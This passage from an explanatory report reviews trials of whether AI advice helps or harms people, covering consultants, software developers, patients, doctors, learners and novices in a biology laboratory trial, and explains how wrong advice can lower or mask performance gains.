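He then has to decide whether the advice was wrong or he followed it badly. Anthis and colleagues note that users of generative AI face considerable uncertainty about whether the fault is theirs or the tool's. They also describe earlier research on simpler algorithms, which found that people abandoned a tool after even minor mistakes and judged it more harshly than a human adviser. Abandoning the tool protects people from bad advice, but they have to recognise that the tool made the mistake.

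A failure is weaker evidence that advice is wrong when the task often fails anyway. Suppose a user initially thinks the advice has a 10% chance of being wrong, and wrong advice always leads to failure. If right advice works 95% of the time, a single failure raises that 10% to 69% by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence). If the task is hard and a beginner would fail half the time even with right advice, one failure raises it to only 18%, two to 31% and three to 47%. A beginner doing difficult work can therefore fail three times and still have reason to blame their own technique, and may follow the same wrong instruction more carefully on the fourth attempt.

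### What remedies achieve

Teaching people to ask better questions is one possible remedy, but it did not measurably improve final rankings in the survival experiment. Koyuturk and colleagues trained about half of the participants to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts and to ask the assistant for criticism and evidence. The rest received general tips on writing prompts. After the special training, the assistant was less likely to put a person's wrong items in the same positions as the person had, but it repeated those items about as often as before.

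Another is to show people more of how the AI reached its answer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Everyone saw its overall verdict. Some also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, and some saw written explanations.

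The separate verdicts made people follow right advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) and reject wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). People became more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Most of the change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. People seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted.

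Accuracy still rose, from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with both separate verdicts and explanations, because following this AI more often helped people overall. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 55% of the time, the separate verdicts would have lowered their accuracy. The experiment had no group without AI, so it measures the effect of the display rather than uplift.

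A third approach makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of this kind on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving their final feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked a button to proceed.

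In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who got the question about assumptions missed the fewest planted errors, and people who got the what-if question missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so no prompt did significantly better than the button. The paper nonetheless concludes that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

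In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than the button (odds ratio 0.45). But this analysis also shows higher accuracy on tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show lower accuracy on them. A likely explanation is that right and wrong feedback were swapped in the coding, in which case the question about assumptions was associated with more accurate feedback. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence for or against such prompts.

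### Advice that is easy to check

Worledge and colleagues had more success with a tool that shows users evidence about the case itself. They built it for default judgments, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which judgment had been granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

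Their assistant gives a recommendation on whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages or tables the recommendation is based on. Users can open the original page with the passage highlighted. For example, a reviewer can confirm the date of a debtor's last payment by reading one quoted sentence instead of searching the file.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students without it judged about 88% of requirements correctly. Students with it judged about 94% correctly, an uplift of 5.3 percentage points, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching through many pages. Students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors on the one about the size of the debt.

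Students still overrelied on the assistant for several requirements, accepting some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. On six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although those differences could be due to chance. Their confidence rose by only about 2 points out of 100, which could also be due to chance.

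It is unclear how much of this success came from the quotations, since no group used the assistant without them. The assistant was also right about 93% of the time, which left few errors to catch. The students had up to 10 minutes per case, and court staff with four minutes might check fewer quotations and miss more of the assistant's mistakes, though they would also make more mistakes without the assistant.

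## Trials in office work, software, medicine and learning

The law students who reviewed debt cases benefited from an assistant that was right about 93% of the time and quoted its evidence. The best-known cases of negative uplift come from trials where the AI was weaker at the task or the people working without it already had good methods.

### Consultants with a misleading spreadsheet

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm. The paper first appeared in September 2023 and used a version of GPT-4 from April 2023. The study randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus training materials on how to prompt it.

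About half of the consultants, 385 people, worked through 18 tasks on inventing a new shoe and bringing it to market. Graders scored their answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 for the control group, 5.7 for the group with GPT-4, and 5.9 for the group with GPT-4 and training. Consultants with AI also completed about 12% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster.

The other 373 consultants got a case that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to fail. It was based on the kind of business case that BCG uses in job interviews. The consultants had to tell the chief executive of an invented company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed how to read it. The researchers tested and revised the case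 several times, aiming for one that people would do well on but GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions, data and interviews.

| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with AI were right about 19 percentage points less often than the control group. (The paper's abstract calls this "19%", but the relative difference is about 23%.) The training may have lowered accuracy further, though the gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

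Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The consultants' performance could affect their annual bonuses, the firm did not reward speed, and nobody had to use what GPT-4 wrote.

Consultants who used AI also wrote better wrong answers. Graders who did not know which brand was right scored the recommendations for coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, after adjusting for differences between people. Wrong recommendations written with AI therefore scored an estimated 7 or so, compared with an average of 6 for right ones written without it. The estimate is rough because only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, but a manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued could easily have preferred the wrong ones.

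The uplift formula gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 misled people. If it recommended the wrong brand to everyone, a is zero and the loss is hq. With h at 0.845 and a loss of 0.19, q is about 0.22, so more than three quarters of the consultants who would have been right without AI were still right with it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do well a "jagged technological frontier", and they place the brand case outside it. That classification is specific to the April 2023 version of GPT-4. A model that interpreted the interview notes correctly would recommend the right brand, and consultants who followed it would do better than they did alone. The researchers note that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

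The researchers also used only one such case, which they chose because GPT-4 would fail it. The 19-point loss therefore shows how much skilled people can lose when the advice is wrong, but not how often such cases come up in consultants' ordinary work.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the METR trial in which AI slowed developers down by 19%. The 16 participants had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether the developer could use AI. The developers finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they could use AI, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude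 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average when developers could use AI. But those tasks happened to be somewhat harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without AI. Adjusting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, which would mean that a task that took an hour without AI took 48 minutes with it. It actually took about 71 minutes. Outside experts were no more accurate, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%.

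The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer than others. They were wrong about how AI affected the time, perhaps because they did each task only once, either with or without AI, and so couldn't compare the two times. Users' own reports are therefore a poor way to tell whether uplift is negative.

Screen recordings show where some of the time went. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they also had to write prompts, wait for the output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up, the checking described earlier, took 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. Code quality looked similar with and without AI, so the extra time did not clearly improve the work.

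Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex, with an average of 1.1 million lines of code.
- The AI was often unreliable.
- It lacked the unwritten knowledge that developers had about their projects.

The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew more about, but the researchers treat their explanations for the slowdown as speculative because the study had so few participants. They also thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

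METR began a follow-up in August 2025 that covered more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newcomers 4% less. Both estimates have wide uncertainty, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for newcomers. Selection effects probably make both estimates of time saved too low.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of five tasks and eight hours on each of the other five, an average saving of 45%. If she keeps the second five out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk having to do them by hand, the trial finds a saving of only 10%. One participant in METR's trial described leaving out tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

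Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Others joined but were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the measured average time without AI is too short, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

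It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because some developers now set an AI agent to work on one task and do something else while they wait. That could bias the results in either direction. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much AI now speeds developers up. The first trial is still good evidence that its 16 developers lost time with the tools of early 2025, but it is a poor guide to the effect of tools in late 2026.

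### Patients and their symptoms

The developers were experts who could judge the AI's output. A trial led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi at the University of Oxford studied members of the public, most of whom had no medical training, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The 1,298 participants in the UK read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use.

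According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%.

People with chatbots were worse than the control group at naming the condition and no better at choosing what to do, although the press release describes both results as "no better than the control group". Most people in the control group used a search engine. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who searched named the condition more than 40% of the time, against an average of 35% for people with chatbots, a difference that Mahdi calls statistically meaningful. Compared with search, the chatbots therefore had negative uplift of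 at least 5 percentage points for naming the condition.

Good models gave so little help partly because participants often gave them incomplete or incorrect information, as the researchers found when they read 30 of the conversations. Two people described the same scenario, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to get medical help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and advised rest in a dark room.

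In the uplift formula, *a* is the accuracy of the advice people receive. A test that gives the model every relevant detail will overestimate this accuracy, probably by a large margin in this trial. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models often mixed good and bad recommendations and that people struggled to tell them apart. Even good advice did not always help, as some participants ignored a correct diagnosis, which is under-reliance.

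It also matters that the control group was free to search. Someone who types symptoms into a search engine sees several possible causes on different pages, while a chatbot may show them only the causes that fit what they chose to mention. If people asked the chatbot instead of searching, they gave up a better source, as in the tax example.

The trial used models that were among the leading ones in late 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Crooks and Liars (2026), a political blog, replied that the company had since phased out the version in the study and that newer models were significantly better at health questions. Better medical knowledge alone would not have changed the result much, because the trial's models already named the right condition in nearly every case when given the full details. A chatbot that asked users about symptoms they had left out might have changed the result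 more.

### Doctors shown wrong advice

Bad medical advice can mislead even doctors, who should be better at spotting it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got these recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

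Doctors given the unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given advice with planted errors. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it.

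Every doctor in this trial had AI. The trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it shows reduced uplift, although it is often read as showing that AI makes doctors worse. Doctors working alone might have scored above 84.9%, below 73.3% or anywhere in between.

An experiment with mammograms has the same limit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, and accuracy fell further among less experienced radiologists. The reported comparison includes no ratings made without a suggestion, so the drop doesn't show that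 using AI made the radiologists worse.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors in dermatology on 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own answer.

Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI assistance. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one of the 46 doctors did worse overall. There was no control group, so a little of the gain may have come from seeing the question a second time.

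The harm depended heavily on whether doctors thought CORA's sources supported its answer. When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor switched in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. Quoted evidence made some of CORA's mistakes more convincing, although it had probably helped the law students catch mistakes.

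By the paper's counts, CORA was right in about 87.5% of decisions. Doctors who were wrong followed its correct advice 64% of the time (p), and doctors who were right followed its wrong advice 35% of the time (q). With h at 0.71, the break-even accuracy is about 57%. CORA's accuracy was well above that, which explains the gain. If CORA had been right only half the time and the doctors had trusted it just as much, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3 points.

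In the Pakistani trial, the share of cases without planted errors was also half. Its doctors may therefore have done slightly worse than they would have without AI, but this is a guess based on results from different doctors answering different questions.

When nobody plants errors in the AI's advice, trials with doctors have mostly found either no clear benefit or a gain. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises several of them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources. In their next trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

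### What people learn

AI can also leave people worse off when all its advice is right. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. One group had an AI assistant and the other did not. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that the assistant was GPT-4o and that the control group had web search and written documentation.

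The group with AI finished about two minutes faster, but this difference could be due to chance. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group averaged 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code.

*How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research, notes that the assistant could produce the correct code whenever asked. Wrong advice is therefore unlikely to have caused the lower scores. Shen and Tamkin hypothesize that people without AI learned from their own mistakes. These participants ran into more errors, including errors in using Trio, and had to work out how to fix them.

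The way people used the assistant also seemed to matter:

- Twelve people relied on it to write or debug most of their code, and their average quiz scores were below 40%.
- Another twelve asked for explanations or put only conceptual questions to it, and they averaged 65% or more.

People chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more motivated or better programmers. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last. A lasting gap could make later AI errors more harmful, because people who can't find mistakes in code are more likely to accept code that contains them.

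Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in secondary-school mathematics. Some students practised with a chatbot built on GPT-4 that would give them answers, others with a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and others with neither. Both chatbots improved practice results. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the first chatbot did worse than those who had practised without one. The students who had used the hint version largely avoided this loss.

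As in the earlier homework example, a trial that stopped at the end of practice would have missed this loss.

### Which of these results are negative uplift

The trials measured different losses, and some of them did not compare people with and without AI:

| Result | Type | Negative uplift? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants chose the wrong brand more often | Wrong answers | Yes, about 19 points |
| Public named the condition less often than people who searched | Wrong answers | Yes, at least 5 points |
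| Doctors scored lower with planted errors | Wrong answers | Not shown, because everyone had AI |
| Experienced developers took longer in early 2025 | Lost time | Yes, 19% more time |
| Programmers and students did worse later without AI | Lost learning | Not on the original task, but yes if the aim was to learn |
| Public chose the right action no more often | No benefit | No |
| Programmers finished the Trio tasks no faster | No benefit | No |

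In the three clear cases, people without AI had good skills or tools to rely on. The consultants got 84.5% right by themselves, the developers had years of experience with their own code, and the public had search engines. None of these trials tested beginners on long practical work, where a person without AI may have little chance of finishing, which leaves much less room for bad advice to worsen the result.

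## Wrong advice to novices in a laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had AI and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It is the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners do practical biology. Most earlier studies asked people for written plans, and the few that tested people in a laboratory were small or short.

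Slightly fewer people finished the main tasks with AI (4 of 77) than without it (5 of 76), and a later study of the participants' records found that the AI had often given wrong advice. These findings are better evidence that AI errors reduced uplift than that they left people worse off, because the people with AI did slightly better on most measures and would probably have done better still with correct advice.

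### What the participants had to do

Most participants (81%) were undergraduates. Half studied a biological science, about a third studied another science or a technical subject, and the rest came from the humanities or other fields. The researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. All participants took a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers randomly split them into two groups.

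The control group could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and public databases, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The trial therefore measured what AI adds to public information.

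The trial had five tasks. The warm-up was to measure very small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), to join pieces of DNA into a specified product (DNA assembly), and to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The final task was to measure an amount of RNA. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as time allowed.

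The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, because someone who fails at any one of them can't build a virus.

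Even a participant who completed every task would not yet have been able to do the real work alone, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and its contents, kept the tasks separate, and simplified some of them.

### The results

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
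| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

Every interval includes zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures.

The clearest sign of benefit was in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference by the trial's test (P = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that at least one would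 show a difference by luck.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got through each one. The group with AI was ahead on all except the final step of DNA assembly. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so an early lead can carry through to later steps. Using a statistical model that allows for this, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

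Another model pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32, although slightly fewer people completed them with AI than without it. The estimate is higher than the raw count suggests because the model also uses the many successes and failures on single tasks, where people with AI mostly did better.

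The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. It also gives about a 22% chance that AI made people less likely to complete the core tasks.

### Why four against five does not show harm

If one more participant with AI had finished, the two groups' rates would have been almost equal, at 6.5% with AI and 6.6% without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the main result.

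The trial's test could not have found harm because it was one-sided, designed to detect only better performance with AI. Its P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time. The same test in the other direction gives a P value of about 0.49, so under the same assumption, a result at least this unfavourable to AI would occur about half the time.

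People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without it, but the 95% interval is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was this imprecise because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a difference that large. At the actual rates, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

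Harm would have been harder still to detect. Suppose AI really does halve a novice's chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 3.3%. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.033, n is about 670. A trial would need about 1,350 people in total, nearly nine times as many as Active Site had.

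Even if the group with AI had done far worse, the result would have been hard to distinguish from chance. If only one person with AI had finished, compared with five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 10% of the time. If nobody with AI had finished, the figure would be about 3%.

Harm from wrong advice is hard to detect in the completion rate, partly because wrong advice could lower that rate by 6.6 percentage points at most. Harm would be easier to detect in a task that many novices can do without AI. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture and more than three quarters at measuring small volumes, so bad advice could have lowered the success rate on either task by much more, but people with AI scored higher on both.

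DNA assembly was the only individual task on which people did worse with AI, with 12 successes compared with 14 without it. If AI did net harm anywhere in this trial, it was probably on this task. The interval for the effect runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9.

### How people used the AI

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They searched the internet less than the control group, so AI partly replaced web searches. Yet people in both groups most often named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells probably teaches a beginner things that a written answer leaves out.

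Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI came to think that it had helped them less. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the work itself probably doesn't explain why the group with AI came to see it as less helpful.

The software developers in METR's study misjudged how AI had affected their work, so the novices' disappointment with AI doesn't show that it harmed their performance. The task results suggest that the novices would have done slightly worse on most tasks without it.

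The researchers found no significant differences in how much AI helped people with different levels of reasoning ability, earlier experience in biology or with AI, or use of YouTube. These comparisons cover only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks, and they are too weak to rule much out. For example, the data are consistent with AI's benefit either shrinking sharply or growing as experience in biology increases.

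People who used AI more heavily did not do significantly better at cell culture either. The extra advice may have helped little, or people may have asked more questions when they were struggling. About 40% of the group never uploaded a picture, although a model can sometimes diagnose a problem from one. Longer training might have helped participants get more out of the same models.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to test, because AI would help experts sooner and that help would matter more for the worst risks. This objection is about which threat to study, so it doesn't change the trial's findings about novices.

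### The wrong pieces

Before touching any equipment for the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set that included many wrong ones, and then choose a suitable method for joining them. According to the trial's paper, the models often gave incorrect answers, even though computers should be good at this kind of problem. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the control group did, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

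In the original analysis, choosing materials looked like a minor obstacle. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task, and the researchers coded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed. About four fifths of the people who had chosen correctly therefore seemed to have failed at the bench, which suggested that they lacked manual skill.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tell a different story. Their reanalysis, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published in November 2026, draws on the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. Many people whom the original study had coded as correct had in fact requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and many of them then used the wrong ones. So the reanalysis looked at what each person actually used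 in their last attempt, before they gave up or ran out of time:

| People with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the correct ones, by the original coding | 56 |
| Used a workable combination in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people made a last attempt that could have worked. Counting only them raises the success rate at the bench from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). More than half of the 60 people who requested materials ended with a plan that would have failed even if an expert had carried it out.

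This makes it less likely that the success rate was low because the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and can't easily write down, though that is a common explanation for why novices fail in a laboratory. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends heavily on such knowledge, for example in judging by eye whether cells are healthy, but most people managed it even without AI. Choosing pieces of DNA takes no manual skill, yet nearly half of those who tried ended up with the wrong ones. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, go further and argue that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse.

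The recount also gives a rough estimate of how much the wrong choices reduced uplift. If all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the whole AI group, compared with 18% of the people without AI, so uplift on DNA assembly would have been about +14 percentage points instead of −3.

That estimate is probably too generous. People who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. The count also doesn't show that AI caused every wrong choice, since some participants may have left out details the model needed or ignored correct advice.

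### What the recount leaves open

The recount covers only the people with AI. It shows how many of them ended up with a plan that couldn't work, but not whether AI made this more or less common, because people without AI had to make the same choice and could also get it wrong. To find out whether AI did net harm at this step, researchers need to count the control group's unworkable plans in the same way.

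The trial's main results are compatible with AI having made people either slightly worse or better at choosing a workable plan for DNA assembly. Fourteen people without AI succeeded at the task, so at least 14 people in that group must have used a workable plan. The full number depends on how often those with a workable plan succeeded at the bench. If they succeeded 41% of the time, like the people with AI, about 34 had a workable plan. That would be five more than in the group with AI, so the AI's advice would have made people slightly worse at choosing. If they succeeded 60% of the time, only about 23 had a workable plan, and AI would have made people better at choosing despite its errors.

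Many people were still using the wrong pieces in their final attempt, even though they could try again and could get an analysis of their product within a day. As in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a beginner who fails once or twice at difficult work has little reason to suspect the instructions.

Limited time made this worse. Even people who succeeded at DNA assembly typically needed two attempts, and participants had other tasks in the same weeks. Someone who began with a wrong plan could use up much of their time before finding out it was wrong.

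### A button that did not exist

Some wrong advice is obviously wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. While designing the pilot, the researchers let volunteers work with a version of ChatGPT that could see, listen and talk. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers called this the "red-button" problem.

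The volunteers found this very confusing, but they couldn't follow the advice because the button didn't exist. They lost time and some trust in the AI, and the error couldn't spoil a later step unnoticed. A wrong piece of DNA could, because it looks like any other liquid in a tube. In the uplift formula, the missing button therefore adds little to q, while a wrong choice of DNA can add a lot.

For the pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues switched to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that gave written answers, and the problem seemed to go away. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to complete a common, harmless procedure with bacteria, which took about three days. All ten had the internet, and five also had o1. Each could make two attempts.

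| Outcome | Without AI (5 people) | With AI (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Tests confirmed the intended product | 2 | 3 |

Every row favours AI, but chance could easily explain each result. If AI made no difference, a gap in AI's favour at least as large as the one in the first row would still occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, including by suggesting how to word a prompt. This help probably made the two groups more alike. A second attempt narrowed the gap from two people to one, as expected if AI helps partly by preventing mistakes that people can also learn from.

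Participants had a different complaint about o1. Its answers were often so long and detailed that sifting through them slowed the work down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should mainly describe how people use AI and where they go wrong, because the studies will rarely be large enough to test whether uplift occurred. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial shows that such description is useful, since the notebooks contained more information about the AI's errors than the completion rates did.

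### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results of Active Site's trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for completing all three core tasks was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do, and greatly overestimated how much AI would help them.

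The 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with median forecasts of 8% success without AI and 16% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, mainly because they overestimated how often novices would succeed even without AI. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. These differences are rough because each group was small.

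The forecasters had good reason to expect more from AI. In early 2025, according to one of the trial's authors, writing for METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts wrote those questions and included the relevant details. A novice has to notice which details matter, describe them to the model and then carry out its answer. Like the patients who left symptoms out of their messages to a chatbot, a novice may omit something important.

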